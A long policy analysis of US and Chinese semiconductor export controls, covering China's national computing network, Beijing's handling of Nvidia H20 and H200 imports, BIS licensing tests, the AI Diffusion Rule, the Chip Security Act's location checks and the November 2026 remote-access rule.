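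4. The software routes the job to a suitable centre, which may be in the same city or in another region.

Distance matters more for some computing jobs than for others. Light travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to the time it takes to get an answer. A chatbot user will not notice, but a surgeon operating by remote control might. For training, the volume of data is the bigger problem, because a petabyte takes about 22 hours to cross a link that carries 100 gigabits a second.

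The network moves whole jobs between centres, so it can't fully combine their computing power. A thousand idle chips in each of fifty cities can handle many small jobs, but they are a poor substitute for 50,000 chips in one place for a large training run, because the usual methods need fast links between chips. The planners appear to recognise this, because chapter 12 also calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters".

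Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the network as a response to American export controls. She argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, but it can reduce waste. Local governments had rushed to build data centres, often without checking demand or the power supply. State companies and agencies tend to run their own machines, and a state-backed think tank puts cloud use in China at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. If operators raised the average use of their chips from 30 to 45 percent of the time, they would get as much extra work done as if they had bought 50 percent more chips.

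Progress is uneven. By the end of March 2026, the eight hubs held more than 80 percent of China's intelligent computing capacity, and the monitoring system covered about 1,370 exaflops, or 72 percent of the national total. But monitoring a data centre is much easier than sending work to it. Sun reports that a national platform for pooling resources had brought together 149 providers with only 163 exaflops between them. He adds that scheduling across regions is not fully in place, and that delays and limited bandwidth between east and west remain unsolved. Mixed hardware makes scheduling harder, because a program written for CUDA will not run on an idle Huawei chip until someone adapts it.

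Electricity is another constraint. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that China's computing centres used nearly twice as much electricity in 2025 as the Three Gorges Dam generates in a year. The government wants more data centres beside the wind and solar farms of regions such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang. Cheap power also makes it easier to rely on less efficient Chinese chips.

### Restrictions on foreign chips

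Beijing does not appear to have published a general ban on American AI chips. Of its best-known measures, one is a public summons and the rest are instructions that unnamed people have described to journalists.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden functions that might let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and claimed that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator's notice contained no technical evidence and imposed no ban. But eight days earlier, the White House had proposed checking the location of exported chips in its AI Action Plan. Checking a chip's location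 is very different from shutting it down, but a buyer who already fears a cut-off has reason to object to both.

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. According to the report, projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The government does not appear to have published the text or withdrawn the guidance. The guidance is consistent with the Five-Year Plan, in which the government promises to buy more "independently innovated products". As reported, it does not cover data centres that companies such as Alibaba or Tencent build entirely with their own money.

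The instruction against the H200 affected those companies more. In January 2026, the same week that BIS published its terms for selling the chip to China, Chinese customs officials told their agents not to let it in. Other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Both accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

By July Beijing had relaxed the bar to something like a quota. Companies could apply for H200s if they said how many they needed and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Beijing wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to favour Chinese chips for running models. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing was trying to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

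By August, purchases needed the NDRC's approval. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, citing the Financial Times, adds that regulators told companies they could send chips to Hong Kong and use them there. The city had too few data centres to house many of the chips, and companies worried about its power supply.

About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Beijing had let several companies import about 10,000 each but had not approved large shipments. The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's third-quarter sales to China of fewer than 100,000 chips, unless Nvidia or its partners still owned most of the stock.

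If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back a great deal of computing power. On paper, 600,000 H200s provide about 590 exaflops, equal to 27 percent of the national capacity reported for June. The shortage also raised prices. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $880,000) on the mainland, three times as much as a year earlier.

Nvidia has ended its H200 sales to China. Acting chief executive Colette Kress announced the decision on 17 November, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing's quota now matters mainly for chips that Nvidia no longer holds or that are waiting in Hong Kong.

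Beijing has been more relaxed about a weaker chip. In September the industry ministry asked companies for their plans to buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that American rules allow in China, and signalled that it might allow the purchases (The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026)). By early December Chinese orders had reportedly passed 10 million, although Nvidia planned to make only 6 million over the next one to two years. 정 (2026) adds in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, a Korean news report, that in early tests by ByteDance and others, large groups of the cards could train small AI models but used more electricity.

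American restrictions are now pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips, as Beijing wanted. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), another Reuters report based on unnamed sources. All three were reacting to the new American rule on remote access, which threatens their access to the Nvidia chips they rent abroad. But Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and one of Huawei's rotating chairmen said in September that the company was limiting foreign sales for that reason.

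### Does Washington overstretch national security?

Beijing mainly objects that the United States presents commercial rivalry as a security threat. On 17 November 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security" and abused export controls to hold back Chinese industry. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he also accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for applying American law abroad. China had challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that the organisation was not the right place to settle national security questions.

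The objection has some support in Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead and in Trump's approval of H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue. But China's idea of security is at least as broad as America's. Its 2015 National Security Law covers the welfare of the people and sustainable economic development as well as sovereignty and territory, and it requires the state to develop key technologies under its own control. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, the American memory maker, citing serious security problems that it did not publicly describe.

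The H200 is a more telling case. Beijing has cited cybersecurity as a reason for keeping American chips out, but it has also worried that large imports would hold back Chinese chipmakers. If officials believed that American chips were unsafe, they would be unlikely to let the country's leading AI developers use them for training, or to consider admitting millions of workstation cards. The quota makes more sense as industrial policy. Protecting an industry can still serve security if the country might lose its foreign supply, but the United States could use the same reasoning to justify protecting its own chip companies.

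China's measures are also harder to contest than US ones. BIS publishes its thresholds and reasons and often invites comments, though it seldom changes its rules in response. Chinese companies may learn of a restriction in a meeting, and a foreign supplier cannot easily challenge an unpublished order.

Beijing has a stronger case when it complains about jurisdiction. Its restrictions on foreign chips apply to what enters China or what the Chinese state helps to fund, and most governments claim a right to make such choices. In 2018, for example, Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment. The American rule that Guo criticised, by contrast, requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. But China also announced rules on rare earths with a similar reach abroad in October 2025, though it later suspended them.

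### Denial and self-reliance

The American aim depends on how far the United States is ahead of China, so every improvement in Chinese chips or algorithms creates pressure for another control. China could in principle reach its own aim without taking anything from the United States, by making enough good chips at home, but that is years away.

The contrast is less clear in the Chinese documents than in the diplomats' speeches. The Five-Year Plan also calls for winning the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition", and Chorzempa sees close similarities between the plan and the American AI Action Plan. Chapter 12 does not discuss military uses of computing power, but a later chapter covers "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", a phrase that has largely replaced "military-civil fusion" in official language. If China no longer needed American chips, it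 would be safer from American pressure and also a stronger military rival, so officials in Washington have little reason to regard self-reliance as purely defensive.

Each policy also strengthens the argument for the other. When Washington tightens its controls, Chinese officials can point to the danger of relying on American chips, and Beijing's refusals of those chips weaken the American argument for selling them.

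China's policy of self-reliance mainly burdens Chinese AI developers, who have to wait for chips, pay more or work with weaker ones. The American policy of denial costs American chipmakers sales and also depends on help from companies in third countries. A data centre operator in Malaysia can mostly ignore China's preference for Chinese chips, but the American policy works only if that operator turns some Chinese customers away.

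## How American law reaches chips in other countries and sorts their buyers

Many AI chips never enter the United States, but American export law applies to them because companies use American technology to design and make them. Whether a sale needs permission depends on the chip, the country it is going to and the company that ultimately owns the buyer.

Suppose that Nvidia designs a B300 in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a data centre operator in Frankfurt orders 5,000 of them. The seller has to work through five questions:

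1. Is the chip a controlled product?
2. Does American law apply to a chip made in Taiwan?
3. Do shipments to Germany need a licence?
4. Do sales to this buyer need a licence, wherever it operates?
5. If a licence is necessary, does an exception or an approved status take its place?

### Which chips BIS controls

AI chips are classified for export as 3A090, and the servers and circuit boards that contain them as 4A090. The strictest category, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. BIS added this measure in 2023 because buyers could otherwise match a large controlled chip by combining several small uncontrolled ones.

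The B300's TPP is more than ten times the threshold for the strictest category. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimetres of silicon, a performance density of about 19. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips. For a processor as large as the H20's, it begins at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia gave the H20 a TPP of about 2,370. In December 2024 BIS also began controlling high-bandwidth memory, so memory stacks can need a licence before anyone attaches them to a processor.

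A contract chipmaker may not know what a customer's finished product can do. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore required chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. One way is to show that the chip has few enough transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, and according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a packaged chip without high-bandwidth memory can escape the presumption if it has fewer than 35 billion and ships in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029.

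### The foreign direct product rule

BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, applies to goods inside the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. A B300 made at a Taiwanese plant falls into neither category. The rules also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 percent. But a chip can contain few American parts and still depend heavily on American know-how.

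The foreign direct product rule covers such chips. It applies to an AI chip if either of these conditions is true:

- The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
- The factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

The B300 meets both conditions because Nvidia's design is American and TSMC makes the chip with American machines. Almost every leading-edge plant meets the factory condition because it uses American tools, so American export law would also cover an AI chip that a French or Korean company designed without American help. An allied government therefore cannot avoid that law just by funding a domestic chip design.

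BIS used an earlier version of the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The version for AI chips dates from October 2022 and at first applied only to certain destinations and buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended it to the whole world. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

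A chip can be subject to American law without needing a licence, but BIS can introduce a licence requirement later. The chip also remains subject to American law when it is resold. If the Frankfurt operator sells its used B300s to a company in Kazakhstan in 2030, American law treats the sale as a "reexport", and the operator has to ask the same five questions as Nvidia did.

BIS has no police powers in Frankfurt or Taiwan. Foreign companies comply mainly because BIS can fine them or cut them off from American technology, which would ruin a company such as TSMC. The threat is weaker against a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

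### Destination and headquarters

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and AI chips need a licence if they are bound for a country in D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) or D:5 (American arms embargoes). Germany is in none of these groups, so sending chips there does not by itself require a licence. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is in D:5. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4, so chips bound for them have needed licences since 2023, even though both countries are American partners. BIS added five more countries in November 2026.

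The seller must then find out who owns the buyer. Under the headquarters test, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company operates elsewhere. The same applies to the other D:5 countries and to Macau. Nvidia can ship to the Frankfurt operator without a licence if the operator belongs to a group headquartered in Munich, but needs one if the group is headquartered in Hangzhou.

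The test can only add a licence requirement. An American company that wants AI chips for its own data centre in Shanghai still needs a licence, because the destination is China.

BIS introduced the headquarters test on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 it moved the test for the strongest chips into the section of the regulations that contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and some exporters wondered whether the headquarters test still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did, everywhere outside the United States. It reasoned that the promise of non-enforcement did not cover the test because the test was older than the Diffusion Rule.

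BIS added that, "until further notice", legitimate data centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had. This protected existing data centres, but their owners had no assurance that the protection would last.

Sellers do most of the work of applying the test. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate. This is easy for a subsidiary that shares its parent's name, but harder for a start-up that moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore and kept its founders and engineers in China. BIS's guidance sets no ownership percentage and does not explain how to treat a company that has moved.

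### Affiliates of blacklisted companies

Sellers must also check the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign companies and people that need a licence to receive some or all American-controlled goods. Huawei has been on it since 2019. For many years the restrictions did not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so the company could keep buying through any that BIS had not named.

BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the affiliates rule. According to a Federal Register notice, the rule automatically extends the restrictions on listed companies to any business at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more of them. BIS adds their stakes together, so a business is covered if one listed company owns 30 percent and another owns 25 percent, although neither controls it alone. The headquarters test, by contrast, is based on a single ultimate parent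 and applies only to AI chips and related products.

The rule immediately affected Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024.

The rule took effect in late September 2025, but BIS suspended it on 10 November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but days earlier BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the same truce. China reciprocated by extending the suspension of its own controls by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Those controls had barred exports of goods with military uses to the 16 companies.

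The restrictions will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. BIS estimated in 2025 that suspending the rule for a year would save exporters only 245 licence applications. That figure understates the rule's importance, since many sellers would drop a customer that might be covered rather than apply for a licence. It also leaves out the cost of checking owners. A European supplier has to decide whether to build an ownership database for a rule that may last, disappear or become part of another trade deal.

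### Exceptions and approved data centres

The Frankfurt operator with a parent in Munich does not need an exception, but a buyer in a restricted country may be able to use one. Two exceptions cover less powerful chips and some that manufacturers do not intend for data centres. Under "Notified Advanced Computing", a seller notifies BIS before shipping eligible chips to China or another D:5 country. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reports that BIS added a companion exception, "Advanced Computing Authorized", in April 2024. This second exception covers other restricted destinations and requires no notice.

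Another exception, "Advanced Compute Manufacturing", lets companies send controlled chips abroad for development, production and storage. Without it, a processor made in one country and packaged in another could need a licence at several steps. BIS created this exception in the Diffusion Rule and kept it after the rule's repeal.

In October 2024, BIS created an approved status, called Data Center Validated End User authorisation, for large data centres that want repeated shipments of the strongest chips. BIS reviews the operator once, and American exporters can then supply the data centre without applying for a licence each time. The host country's government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

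Approved status gives an operator a faster and more predictable supply of chips. The host government now vouches to a foreign state for a private company on its territory. BIS can withdraw the status, so an approved data centre still depends on American permission.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Under these tests, most sales to most countries need no licence. The Biden administration tried to reverse that default in its last week. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a BIS rule, required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country but exempted favoured buyers.

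The rule sorted countries into three groups. The top group comprised the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in these places could receive chips there without a licence or a national limit. The bottom group comprised Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS would normally refuse licences.

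The remaining countries, about 120 of them, were in the middle group. Licensed exports to each could total up to about 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's limit by signing a security agreement with the United States.

Small orders did not count towards the cap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* puts the allowance at 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. That was enough for most universities and hospitals, and for many companies that only wanted to run models.

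Approved data centre operators could also exceed the national cap. BIS created two kinds of approved status, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. "Universal" status let a company from the United States or a partner country build data centres in much of the world under a single authorisation. "National" status let a company from the middle group apply to build in one country at a time, up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

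Universal status came with quotas by region. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. Because these limits were percentages of a company's total, they favoured big American cloud companies over local buyers. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put the equivalent of 70,000 in India, more than India's cap for ordinary licensed purchases.

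BIS also controlled model weights, meaning a model's learned parameters. It reasoned that a model's design is often public or easy to copy, whereas its weights are costly to produce. Weights are also easy to move, since even those of a trillion-parameter model fit on an ordinary hard drive. The control covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for American and partner-country companies that stored them securely in a top-group country.

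A middle-group country could have trained a model at that threshold without exceeding the chip cap. Its full allowance of 50,000 H100s, running in one cluster at 40 percent of peak speed, would have performed 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Training the model would have left the country little capacity for anything else.

### The case for the rule

BIS gave three main reasons for controlling chip exports worldwide. First, any export creates some risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally with strong controls. Second, Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. Third, BIS considered American leadership in AI a security interest in itself, which meant keeping the largest training clusters in places with a low risk of misuse.

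BIS accepted that the policy needed limits, because foreign companies would find uses for AI that American companies would miss, and American developers might need to build large clusters abroad. It tried to permit both under American supervision through the caps, small-order allowance and approved statuses.

The diversion argument is the strongest of the three. A control that covers only China and its subsidiaries fails if a middleman in an uncontrolled country can order thousands of chips and forward them. A national cap would at least have left fewer chips to divert. The Diffusion Rule also had some support in the AI industry. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, backed it in April 2025 and asked for a smaller licence-free allowance, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones.

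But the risk of diversion does not explain the boundary between the top and middle groups very well. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria, Czechia and the Baltic states, were in the middle one. All 27 apply the same EU regulation on exports of goods with military uses, although national authorities enforce it. The boundary did not follow NATO membership either, since Ireland, which has never joined, was in the top group and Portugal, a founding member, was in the middle one.

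The boundary also ran through the EU's single market, where goods normally move freely between countries. A German company could have installed 10,000 H100s in Leipzig without a licence, but it would have needed a licence or approved status from Washington to install them in Wrocław, across the border in Poland.

### Objections and the decision not to enforce it

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk, and that all EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also protested. The rule ranked Poland below Spain and Belgium, which was hard for the Polish government to explain at home because the country then spent a larger share of its national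 income on defence than any other NATO member.

Switzerland, which is neutral and outside the EU, sought talks with Washington. Its universities do a great deal of AI research, and its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia processors of the H100's generation. A second machine of that size would have used about a fifth of the Swiss cap.

Most large American suppliers opposed the rule. Nvidia argued that it would burden ordinary data centres and weaken American competitiveness, and Oracle warned that it would give much of the world market to Chinese companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that customers in the middle group now doubted they could rely on American supply, and that they would look elsewhere. All three companies had sales at stake, but Smith's point does not depend on that, because a buyer planning a data centre for ten years has to consider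 what the cap might be after 2027.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

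The announcement left the rule's text in the regulations, so for the next 18 months exporters had to work out which parts BIS still regarded as binding. One result was the confusion over the headquarters test. BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

### The draft of March 2026

The Trump administration then considered a worldwide licence requirement of its own. On 5 March 2026 Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft with conditions that tightened as the number of chips increased. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would require permission for nearly all AI chip exports.

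Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips would qualify for a licence exemption only if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented anyone from linking them into a larger cluster. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give assurances to the United States. For up to 200,000, American export control officials might also visit the site. Above that, the United States could ask the buyer's country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

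A Chinese analysis, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), says that the draft counted chips in units of Nvidia's GB300 and that the largest projects would need both the guarantees and the investment. Alper and Nellis present the two requirements as alternatives. The difference matters a lot to a country that could offer tight security but has little capital to invest abroad.

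| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Draft reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the limits | Buyer's country and headquarters, with totals for each middle-group country | Number of chips in a purchase or installation |
| Close allies | 18 partners largely exempt | No general exemption |
| Small orders | About 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer without a licence | Fewer than 1,000 GB300s, exempt only with monitoring and software against clustering |
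| Larger orders | About 50,000 H100s per middle-group country through 2027, more with approved status or a government agreement | Government assurances for up to 100,000 chips; possible site visits for up to 200,000 |
| Largest projects | Regional quotas for companies with universal status | Investment in American AI data centres, security guarantees or both |
| Model weights | Licence for the most advanced closed models | No control |
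| Outcome | BIS never enforced it | Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March 2026 |

The draft was more generous in quantity. If a GB300 has about the same TPP as a B300, 100,000 of them total 5.4 billion TPP. That is nearly seven times what the Diffusion Rule allowed an entire middle-group country without special status, and the draft's threshold applied to a single buyer. Poland would have gained from the change, but Germany would have lost, because its companies would have needed permission for purchases that the Biden administration had allowed without it.

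Site visits and assurances address diversion, but the investment condition served a different purpose, since a German investment in a Texan data centre would not stop chips from being diverted from Germany. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could help against diversion, but that its worldwide scope suggested the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies". The Commerce Department replied that it would not return to Biden's "burdensome" approach and that it wanted to formalise the model of its Gulf agreements, in which the buyers' countries had promised to invest in the United States.

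Fudan University stresses the loss of control for host countries. It predicts that operators would have to tell American officials about their customers, business model and the design of their AI models, and that officials might inspect servers and operating records. Its example is Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with capacity from 200,000 GB300s. Some of these predictions are conjecture based on existing BIS procedures, and a Chinese university has reason to emphasise the drawbacks of American supply. But a British or French official could reasonably share the concern, since the Reuters account also includes site visits.

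A White House official told the news site Axios that the proposal did not reflect Trump's views on export controls. On 13 March, about a week after the proposal became public, the White House budget office's website showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the draft. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quotes no reason for the decision, though an official said the discussions had been preliminary.

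The two proposals show that an allied government's position can change greatly without any change in its own conduct. Although neither plan ever applied in practice, Germany would have had nearly unrestricted access to chips under the first and faced possible site visits under the second, which came within 14 months.

### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

A licence depends on what the buyer says about where the chips will go. The proposed Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would add a check after delivery. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled chips sent to any foreign country, including Germany and Japan as well as places with a record of smuggling.

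Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves as possible mechanisms. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which need not be a tracking device.

The signal method, often called a ping, estimates a chip's distance from the time data take to travel. In a typical design, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Data cannot travel faster than light does in optical fibre, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

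A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has extracted its key and put it in a decoy. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that it is far away, because ordinary network congestion can also cause delay. No reply could mean smuggling, a broken machine or a data centre with no outside connection, which some military and research users require, so someone would still have to visit the site.

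Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version of the bill refers to "periodic" audits, which could give smugglers time to prepare. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues for visits that are random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The criticism is sound, although the Commerce Department could still choose to make its visits unannounced.

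The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Trust may be a bigger obstacle than feasibility. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions, and allied buyers may also dislike a chip that reports its location to a foreign company or government.

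The bill is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking tools. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill as of 9 December, and Bloomberg expected them to approve the new controls within days.

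Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A server in Kuala Lumpur can pass every check while a customer in Beijing trains a model on it. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until November 2026, a data centre could therefore rent Chinese customers chips that it would have needed a licence to sell them.

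## The November 2026 rule on five countries and on remote access

In November 2026 the US government closed much of the gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced two main licence requirements:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.
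- Suppliers and operators need a licence for chips in any overseas data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China.

BIS is mainly concerned that Chinese companies could rent chips to train advanced AI models, which could then help with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

The document is an "interim final rule", so it took effect on publication, 19 November, although BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the 132-page rule without first consulting the public.

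The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen that happen before. The rule's origin suggests that the push for tighter controls came from outside the bureau, whose head had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales to China faster.

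### Shipments to the five countries

BIS describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The licence requirement covers shipments to them from the United States or third countries, and transfers within each of them. A Malaysian company that sells its used H100 servers to another Malaysian company therefore needs a US licence.

A recipient needs no licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Companies from allied countries get no such exemption. Microsoft can bring B300 chips into Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data centre industry, without a licence, but a Japanese telecoms company building a data centre there needs one.

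The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in the five countries to show that a chip made for them at a foreign plant is not a controlled data centre chip. This could affect a Singaporean start-up that has its chips made at TSMC, even if it never buys an Nvidia product.

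For most other countries, the rule removes the threat of licensing by formally repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the control on model weights. Poland and Switzerland, which the Diffusion Rule had placed in its middle group, can again be sure that ordinary chip shipments need no licence.

### Computing power supplied to Chinese companies

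The remote access requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. Suppose that a Malaysian operator rents H100s, with a TPP of about 15,800 each, to a company headquartered in Hangzhou:

- 500 H100s provide about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold.
- 1,000 H100s provide about 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence.

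The limit is about 760 H100s or 222 B300s. Three of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks with chips as powerful as the B300 would stay just below it, and a fourth would exceed it. Even the operator with 500 H100s would need a licence to bring in more chips, because it is a Malaysian company in Malaysia.

TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. Renting 1,000 H100s for a day therefore exceeds the threshold, while renting 700 for a year does not.

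The threshold is low compared with what frontier training requires. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But they could still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A cluster just under the threshold could do the same work in about five months. The limit therefore fits fairly well with BIS's aim of hindering advanced training, while leaving Chinese companies room to run models and train smaller ones.

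BIS tried to stop operators from getting around the threshold by splitting a cluster across sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Malaysian operator provides 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 at a linked site in Thailand, it exceeds the threshold.

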